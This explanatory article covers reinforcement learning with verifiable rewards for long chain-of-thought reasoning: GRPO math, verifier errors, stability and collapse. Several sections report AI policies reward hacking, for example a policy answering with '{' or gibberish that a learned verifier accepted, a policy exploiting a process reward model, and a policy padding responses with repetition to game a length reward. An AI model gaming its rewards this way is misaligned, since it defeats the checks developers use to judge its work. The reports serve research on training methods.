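# Verifiable rewards in long chain-of-thought reinforcement learning: why they stabilise training, and why the data for them is scarce

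## What is reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and what makes a reward verifiable?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer the developers already know, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They apply it late in training, after pretraining on a large body of text and usually after some training on examples of good responses.

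### One training step

One problem in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is to add up the primes below 20. Researchers call the model in training the policy, since it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy might generate eight complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its distribution. Suppose two rollouts end in the correct answer, 77, while the other six leave out 2, count 1 as a prime or make a mistake in the addition. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, so a checking program can extract it with a simple pattern search. The program compares only the boxed answer with 77, so the two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, regardless of what comes before the box.

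These rewards still have to become an instruction about which way to move the policy, and how far. That quantity is the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than expected. Shao and colleagues introduced a cheap way of computing it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

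Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and a wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula depends only on $p$, the share of correct rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that correct rollouts get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong ones get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so each rollout with the rarer outcome has the larger advantage in magnitude. If seven of the eight rollouts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure would have had −2.65. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong,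 every reward would equal the mean and the problem would contribute nothing to the update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A problem is therefore useful for training only while the policy sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

The update raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. For each rollout it maximises

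$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a set band in a single round. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself; the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. When only the final answer earns a reward, every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. A correct response of 5,000 tokens thus gets credit for its dead ends along with its decisive step.

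GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO takes its baseline from a second neural network, called the value model or critic, which learns to predict the reward that a partial response will lead to. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves memory and compute by using the group average as the baseline.

Training runs repeat this step thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first training on example responses. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 responses. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to 65,536. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million checked responses, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition,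 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Long chains of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) use "long chain of thought" only for chains that are unusually long and also show more sophisticated behaviour. One such behaviour is branching and backtracking, in which the model explores several paths and returns to an earlier point when a path proves wrong. The other is error validation and correction, in which the model detects and repairs mistakes in its own steps. A chain that only repeats itself for ten thousand tokens therefore does not qualify.

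DeepSeek-AI gives an example from the middle of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, in which the model works on an equation with one square root nested inside another. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, interrupts itself with "Wait, wait", and returns to the original equation to re-examine each step. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the response, yet responses grew steadily longer during training and this kind of reflection became more common.

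It is less clear that reinforcement learning creates these habits. Yeo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in a similar way and counted words such as "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively". Accuracy rose steadily, but the words became no more frequent, and the model already showed some of the behaviour before this training. They suspect that models learn the component skills in pretraining, perhaps from discussion forums where people try approaches and correct one another, and that reinforcement learning mainly recombines them.

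The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce finished responses from a fixed collection. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, in which training adjusts the probability of the tokens in a set of responses according to each response's weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from the fixed collection and all have weight 1. In reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the responses, and the reward determines the sign and size of each weight. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs a complete worked solution for every problem, while reinforcement learning can use just the final answer.

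Rejection sampling falls between the two. It generates many responses, discards those with wrong answers, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It uses the same answer key as RLVR, but the model learns nothing from the discarded responses.

Many developers combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought from a stronger model, which brought it to 54.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 59.4%. When they fine-tuned on short chains of thought instead, reinforcement learning barely improved the score.

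### What does the checking

The verifier is the program that assigns the reward. In its simplest form, it takes the problem $x$ and the response $y$ and returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

By contrast, Lambert gives the request "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics." Scoring a response means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which no answer key can settle. Developers handle such cases with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict how good a response is, often by training on comparisons between pairs of responses. Its score is an estimate, and the policy may learn to produce responses that it scores too highly. Raising the reward this way without doing the intended task any better is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek-AI cites it as a reason for not using neural reward models on its reasoning tasks. GRPO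 works with both verifiable rewards and reward models, and Shao and colleagues first used it with a reward model.

Answer matching is the most common kind of verification in mathematics. A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or by symbolic algebra. The rules are harder to write than they look. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a program comparing strings may treat as different even though they are equal.

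For code, the verifier runs the response against tests. In Lambert's example, the response must be a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number. The tests call it with 0, 1 and 10 and check that it returns 0, 1 and 55, and the response gets its reward only if all three pass. Tests are used instead of an answer key because many different programs would be correct. Proof checkers such as Lean, which mechanically verify each step of a formal proof, are similar verifiers. Programs that check whether a response followed a formatting instruction are also similar, though less closely.

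A model-based verifier is a language model that reads a response alongside a reference answer and judges whether the two agree. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes models fine-tuned for this comparison from general-purpose models prompted to make it. Such verifiers are most useful when answers are too complicated for rules to parse. Like a reward model, a model-based verifier is a neural network, but the reference answer narrows its task from judging whether a response is good to judging whether it matches. It can still be fooled. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based verifiers beat rule-based ones on fixed sets of responses but are more vulnerable to reward hacking once a policy trains against them.

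Any of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward, such as a program with a bug that the tests miss. A false negative is a correct response that doesn't earn the reward, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Which cases count as errors depends on what the developers want. A correct answer reached by a lucky guess is a false positive if they want valid reasoning, but a true positive if they care only about the answer.

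Mroueh proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the probability of earning the reward ends up higher than it started. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

The reference answer can also be wrong. A gold label is a reference answer that someone has confirmed to be correct, such as those supplied with the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. A silver label is probably right but unconfirmed. Yeo and colleagues use "silver" for solutions extracted from web pages, which are far more plentiful than gold labels. A wrong label causes both kinds of error, because the verifier rejects correct responses and rewards any that repeat the label's mistake.

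### How the method spread

Training on correctness is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had applied it to language models for some years before it got its current name. Lambert traces the approach back to STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to improve chains of thought. VinePPO later trained a model on mathematics problems with a PPO-style algorithm and a reward of 0 or 1.

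The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning a pretrained model into a general assistant. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function and trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Lambert and his colleagues had planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but a unit test can verify an answer even when there is no single correct answer to match.

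OpenAI's o1 had already shown what heavy training of this kind could achieve. The method spread after January 2025, when DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a description of its training. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from that year. By December, Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

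In a study published a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1, Yeo and colleagues claim that verifiable rewards are essential for stabilising reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and that these rewards are difficult to scale up because high-quality problems with human-checked answers are scarce. The conference version, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also calls scaling verifiable rewards critical. The stability claim is more a premise of the study than a result. The main experiments all use verifiers that use a reference answer, and none trains a matching policy against a learned reward model to see whether it performs worse.

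### Three meanings of stability

It is also not obvious what "stabilising" covers, because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

One is agreement between the measured reward and true accuracy. The measured reward, which comes from the verifier, can keep rising while the policy gets no better at the task. When this happens, Gupta and Joshi call it a plateau if the true reward stalls and divergence if it falls. The training curve looks healthy in both cases, so the problem is visible only on a separate test with trustworthy answers.

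Another is bounded length. Yeo and colleagues saw chains of thought grow until they exceeded the 16,000-token limit and accuracy dropped, even though the reward was simply 1 for a correct answer. Chains can also become too short, particularly when developers add rewards for brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines a run as collapsed when the average reasoning trace shrinks below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500, for example) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

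The remaining sense is whether the updates keep improving the policy or begin to wreck it. The warning signs are numerical, such as abnormal gradients or a sudden change in how varied the policy's token choices are. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied one such sign in a model with 30 billion parameters. Training systems commonly use one piece of software to generate rollouts and another to compute updates. Both hold the same parameters, so they should assign the same probability to every token, but small numerical differences arise, and in these runs the gap widened as training went on. Dong and colleagues explicitly separate this from reward hacking, because it does not require a faulty verifier. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), abrupt collapse is common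 in GRPO runs that start from a pretrained model and use only verifiable rewards, while PPO tends to be steadier in comparable settings.

Yeo and colleagues call verifiable rewards essential but do not specify which of these they mean. The benefit they mention in their introduction, helping to avoid reward hacking, concerns only the agreement between reward and accuracy.

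## Why does checking answers against known solutions keep training stable?

Checking answers against known solutions keeps training stable mainly because it leaves the policy few ways to earn more reward except by getting more answers right. With a learned reward model, the policy can also earn more by finding responses that the model overrates. Answer checking does not prevent runaway response length or numerical breakdown, which can ruin a run even when every reward is correct.

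### A standard that stays the same

If the problem is to add up the primes below 20, the verifier compares the boxed answer with 77. It makes the same comparison at the ten-thousandth training step as at the first, however much the policy has changed.

A fixed standard is not enough by itself to keep training stable. A frozen reward model also gives the same response the same score throughout training, but the policy's responses change. The reward model learned from a sample of responses, and as training moves the policy away from that sample, there is little reason to trust the model's scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% when they came from a stronger generator.

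Comparing a number with 77 involves no such extrapolation, although rules can still fail on unfamiliar ways of writing an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. It took as the truth the judgement of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI that agreed closely with two human annotators. On four mathematics datasets, about 99% or more of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers. One mistake was rejecting 45° when the reference answer was π/4. The verifiers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

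Although a rule-based verifier becomes less accurate as the policy improves, nearly all of its errors are correct answers marked wrong. These errors can slow learning and may bias the policy toward one notation over another, but they don't reward wrong answers.

### Style and length

A policy generates thousands of tokens in each response, but only the few in the boxed final answer directly affect the reward. A confident tone, tidy numbered steps or an extra page of explanation therefore does not raise the reward unless it helps the policy reach the right answer.

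Reward models take all of this as input, and can learn to reward it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a reward model for helpfulness on pairs chosen so that preferred and rejected responses were of similar length overall. Otherwise the model might have learned to favour longer responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct measurement on a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Researchers trained a policy against it with GRPO and then rephrased the policy's responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain came from wording.

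Giving no reward for style also has a drawback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain, and its reward did not discourage either problem. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a separate reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### Small gaps over thousands of updates

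Even a reward model that is nearly always right can make training go wrong, because each update builds on the ones before. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a stock phrase that slightly raises their score, and that each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.01. The phrase will appear in 2.7% of responses after 100 updates, 59% after 500 and 99.5% after 1,000. Growth in a real run would be less regular, but an error that hardly matters on a fixed set of test responses can likewise come to affect most responses over a long run.

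Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect before RLVR had its name. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, the proxies. Gao and colleagues then trained policies against the proxies and tracked what the large model thought of the results. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

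$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. The constant $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Any optimisation beyond that point makes the policy worse. Larger proxies and more training data for them led to better true scores. A penalty on the KL divergence was no cure in these experiments, as it had the same effect as stopping early.

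The fall in the true score suggests that the proxies' errors depend on features of the response that the policy can learn to produce. A moving standard cannot explain the fall, because the proxies stayed frozen throughout. Plain noise is also a poor explanation. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation merely selects for lucky noise, but the true score still rises with the proxy's. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have found the same rise and fall when they train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

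DeepSeek-AI objected to neural reward models on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and also because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the whole process. Retraining is the obvious remedy when a reward model falls behind the policy, but an answer key never needs it. DeepSeek-AI used reward models for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps might lead to reward hacking. This evidence comes from experience with a very large training effort, not from a comparison of the two kinds of reward on the same mathematics problems.

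### When every attempt is wrong

GRPO adds a further difficulty for learned rewards, because it divides by the spread of the scores in each group. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and all four are wrong. A reward model gives them low and nearly equal scores, as it should. Their mean is 0.11 and their standard deviation is 0.0158, which leads to these advantages:

| Wrong response | Reward-model score | Advantage | Correctness reward | Advantage |
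|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.12 | +0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | −1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.13 | +1.26 | 0 | 0 |

Response D is no better than the others, yet the update makes it more likely. Its advantage is nearly three-quarters of the +1.73 that a correct response received when two attempts out of eight succeeded. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave the advantages unchanged, so lowering the scores in this way would not help. The update reinforces whatever distinguishes D from C, perhaps a phrase or a layout, as if it made the response better.

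Under the correctness check, the four rewards are equal and cause no update. (If the objective includes a KL penalty, that term still pulls the policy towards its reference copy.)

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve, and there may be many of these. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured their share for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the model produced no correct attempt in the group for 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and after one pass through the data the share was still 39.9%. On a harder dataset, DAPO-MATH, it fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. *VeriGate* therefore tried using a process reward model to provide a training signal on these problems, and in doing so made some of the most direct comparisons of learned and verifiable rewards.

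### What happens when only the reward changes

Yeo and colleagues assume that verifiable rewards stabilise training and do not run an experiment that isolates this effect. Their closest comparison, between a rule-based and a model-based verifier, covers final accuracy, not stability.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer. One of their runs used GRPO with an ordinary answer check. Another replaced the check with a process reward model of 7 billion parameters, and took the product of its step scores as the reward for the whole response. They also tried two variants in between. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH-500:

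| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Process reward model, step scores multiplied | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Answer check, with the multiplied scores only where every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Process reward model, each step credited separately | 67.7% | 34.0% |

The drop from 71% to 31% is a difference between two separate runs. There is good evidence that reward hacking caused it. Agrawal and colleagues scored the policies' responses with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. The policy trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on the model used to train it but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, apparently because it had learned the first model's quirks. A policy trained with their own method, which uses the answer check wherever it can, averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively.

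In the third run, the process reward model ranked wrong answers against one another, as in the example of responses A to D, and this did no visible harm. Amplified differences between wrong answers seem tolerable as long as the answer check determines the reward whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. The fourth run had no answer check, yet it lost only a few points on each test. Most of the damage in the second run therefore came from how it turned the learned scores into a reward, rather than from the lack of an answer key.

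The size of the policy also matters. A policy with 7 billion parameters scored 92.3% on GSM8K when trained with the answer check and 92.0% when trained with the multiplied scores. The gap should have been much wider if learned rewards always destabilised training.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares training runs that all had access to the reference answers and differed only in how they matched responses to them. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. With rules alone, the model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0%. In the other runs, a model-based verifier rechecked answers that the rules had rejected, so it could accept more answers but could not reject any that the rules had accepted. Using an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier raised the average to 57.3%, because it accepted correct answers that the rules had missed.

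The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model on examples of good verdicts. On a fixed set of responses, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it failed badly as a verifier in training. After about 450 steps the measured reward shot up, while the reward according to GPT-4o diverged from it and later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The same thing happened on general science questions, where the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.4% before any training and 41.4% after training with rules alone.

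That verifier was fooled even with the correct answer in its prompt, so a known solution does not keep training stable if the policy can fool the comparison. Some learned verifiers held up, including xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. When xVerify did the second check, the measured reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run, and accuracy was still at its highest near the end, after 550 steps. The researchers think a verifier that reasons in writing is easier to fool because the policy's answer can steer what it writes.

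Together these studies fill only part of the gap left by Yeo and colleagues. They support the narrower claim that training stays stable when the policy cannot find wrong answers that earn reward. In mathematics, matching answers by rule reliably keeps the policy from finding such answers, but a learned checker can also do this, and having a known answer does not guarantee it. The evidence is weakest for the long chains of thought that Yeo and colleagues had in mind. Agrawal and colleagues trained ordinary instruction-following models, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* capped responses at 8,192 tokens, half the limit that Yeo and colleagues used.

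### Correct answers and sound reasoning

A reward for the final answer does not check the reasoning before it. The policy can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, or write an argument that does not influence its answer. Researchers disagree about how far RLVR corrects this by itself.

The optimistic case comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that a sound chain of thought is more likely to end in the right answer than a flawed one. Call the two probabilities $p_{\text{sound}}$ and $p_{\text{flawed}}$, and let $q$ be the share of chains that are sound. In a large group, the average advantages are then

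$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-q)(p_{\text{sound}}-p_{\text{flawed}})}{s}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{q\,(p_{\text{sound}}-p_{\text{flawed}})}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common even though the verifier never looks at it. Suppose that 30% of chains are sound, that sound chains succeed 90% of the time, and that flawed ones succeed 20% of the time. A sound chain then has an average advantage of +1.00 and a flawed one −0.43.

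These are averages, however. A flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound chain that reaches it. In this example, about a third of the rewarded responses are flawed.

Wen and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RLVR, with Qwen2.5-32B, the model it started from. Such comparisons often use pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The original model catches up on this measure when $k$ is large, so other researchers had argued that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a judge model also found the reasoning correct. The trained model then stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was much smaller on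 easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on one with many physics problems.

They also repeated the training and tracked the reasoning throughout. It improved from early on, but not completely. After 400 steps, the policy answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time, yet on the median problem the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. Answer checks cannot fix the reasoning the judge rejected, because when every answer in a group is correct, they all receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

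Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked a different question: whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. They cut each chain off after its first $k$ tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it would have given after the full chain of $T$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is the average distance between these early probabilities and the final one:

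$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A value near zero means the answer was settled before the reasoning began. A second measure, sufficiency, is whether another language model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

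Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Accuracy improved, but the reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. On a task involving a series of matrix operations, for instance, the model gave the correct final matrix more often while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, training with reasoning worked much better.

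The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues' argument assumes that sound chains succeed more often than flawed ones, which is not true when the answer does not depend on the chain. In that case $p_{\text{sound}}$ and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ are about equal, both average advantages vanish, and the reward has no effect on the quality of the reasoning. A small model can apparently learn to answer many of the puzzles without relying on its chain. AIME problems are much harder to answer without working them out, so the argument fits competition mathematics better.

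Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to fine-tune the model on a few worked examples before RLVR. On eight of the worst tasks, 64 examples from a stronger model raised both measures substantially, and accuracy after RLVR rose from about 30% to 50% or more. The second is to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. However, rewarding sufficiency puts a language model back into the reward, which brings back the risk of hacking. Yu and colleagues checked for one obvious form of hacking, where the policy restates the question in its reasoning, and the improvement remained after they removed the restatements.

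## Why can training collapse even when every reward is correct?

A correct reward shows which attempts succeeded. Training can still collapse if the attempts grow too long, if they become too similar to compare, or if the software computes the wrong update from them.

### Responses that outgrow the window

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long chains of thought from a stronger model, then trained both with PPO on the MATH problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and nothing else affected the reward. The prompt and response shared a window of 16,384 tokens, with 14,336 left for the response. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until many hit the limit. Accuracy then fell, at some steps to near zero.

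None of these rewards was wrong, since a response cut off at the length limit has no final answer and earns nothing. Before responses reach the limit, training favours longer ones if the model solves more problems when it checks its work and tries alternatives. Lengths vary between attempts, so as the average rises, the longest attempts begin to exceed the limit. They fail while shorter attempts at the same problem succeed, and the updates start to favour shorter responses. Yeo and colleagues saw signs of this pressure towards shorter responses, because the share that exceeded the limit levelled off before it reached 100%.

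The counter-pressure works only while some attempts finish. Suppose that a policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and that 60% of its finished responses are correct. If half of its responses overrun, all eight attempts fail 6% of the time. This rises to 61% if 90% overrun, and to 95% if 99% overrun. In GRPO, a group of eight failures causes no update, so the push towards shorter responses weakens as more responses overrun.

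*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) recorded a collapse like this. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and never recovered. Over the same steps, its responses filled the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time got no signal from differences in reward. This was one run with one variant of GRPO, and the same variant had the best average score among the 3-billion-parameter models in the comparison. The explanation also applies only partly to the results of Yeo and colleagues, who used PPO, which compares each response with its critic's prediction rather than with a group of responses.

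### Making the reward depend on length

To control length, Yeo and colleagues replaced the flat reward with what they call the cosine reward. It follows three rules. Correct responses earn more than wrong ones. Among correct responses, shorter ones earn more, which discourages waste. Among wrong responses, shorter ones lose more, which encourages the policy to keep working when it is likely to be wrong. For a response of $L$ tokens, the reward is

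$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward as the length approaches the limit $L_{\max}$. (The arguments in the paper's appendix, taken in their printed order, would swap the two; this version follows the paper's definitions.) In the main experiments the reward for a correct response fell from 2 to 1 with length, and the reward for a wrong one rose from −10 to 0. Responses that hit the limit got −10. These are the rewards at a quarter and three-quarters of a 14,336-token limit:

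| Length of response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 10,752 tokens | +1.15 | −1.46 |

With this reward, response length and training accuracy were much steadier, and scores on other benchmarks improved. The results depend heavily on the reward's settings. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise from 0 to 10 as responses got longer, response length grew explosively.

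The cosine reward has a loophole, as the table shows. A policy that has an answer after 3,584 tokens can give it at once or continue to 10,752 tokens. Continuing lowers the reward by 0.71 if the answer is right and raises it by 7.07 if it is wrong. Even if the extra tokens do not improve the answer, they raise the expected reward unless the answer is at least 91% likely to be right. The policy therefore gains by padding its responses to hard problems.

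With enough training, the model hacked the length term that was supposed to stabilise it, even though the answer check was as sound as before. It lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and it used the word "alternatively", a rough sign of branching, less often.

Yeo and colleagues countered with a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens. Whenever a sequence of 40 tokens had already appeared in the response, each token in the repeat got −0.05. How far back this penalty should reach depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. A token's advantage in PPO includes the rewards that come after it, and each counts for less by a factor of $\gamma$ per token of distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 500 tokens later has less than 1% of its weight, so the blame stays close to the repetition. The reward for the final answer has to reach much further, because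 the decisive step may come thousands of tokens before the answer. They therefore gave each kind of reward $m$ its own discount factor:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{m,t+l}$ is the reward of kind $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens after token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction.

The model scored 50.4% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Training without discounting raised this to 55.7%, and discounting only the repetition penalty, at 0.999 or 0.99, raised it to about 58%. Discounting both the penalty and the answer reward at 0.99 resulted in 47.9%, below the starting score. When Yeo and colleagues discounted the answer reward heavily, the model kept abandoning approaches that did not work immediately.

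### Problems that leave nothing to compare

Even when length is under control, every attempt in a group can get the same reward. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, eight attempts all get the same reward with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. As the policy improves, more problems reach these high values of $p$, so each update uses fewer informative responses and becomes noisier.

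*DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used modification of GRPO, requires each group in its objective to contain at least one correct and one wrong response. The system samples more problems than it needs, drops the groups whose rewards are all equal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes this as a remedy for the instability that zero gradients cause.

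The remedy takes more compute. If 60% of groups are uninformative, the policy has to generate 2.5 times as many responses to fill the same batch. Developers can avoid some of this extra generation by estimating each problem's difficulty beforehand and removing those that are too easy or too hard, but the estimates go out of date as the policy improves. Filtering also increases the need for data, because problems that the policy reliably solves drop out and developers have to replace them with harder ones that have checkable answers.

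### Attempts that run out of room

Suppose two attempts follow the same sound argument, but one states its answer 100 tokens before the limit and the other hits the limit a few lines short of its answer. They get opposite advantages for nearly identical reasoning. The second attempt's reward of 0 correctly records that no answer arrived in time, but it is noise as a judgement of the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite *DAPO* for the point that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward.

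*DAPO* responds by adjusting the reward for overlong responses according to their length. Another option is masking, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. Gupta and Joshi report that masking helps when the token limit is short but not when it is long. A plausible reason is that a short limit cuts off many good attempts, while most responses that exceed a long limit are stuck in a loop and should be penalised. Masking also removes the penalty that keeps responses from growing too long.

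### Too little variety, or too much

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 95–5 split has 0.20, and a certain choice has 0. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's average entropy started at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and was soon almost zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It happened even when they used each batch of responses for only one update, so reusing old responses was not the cause.

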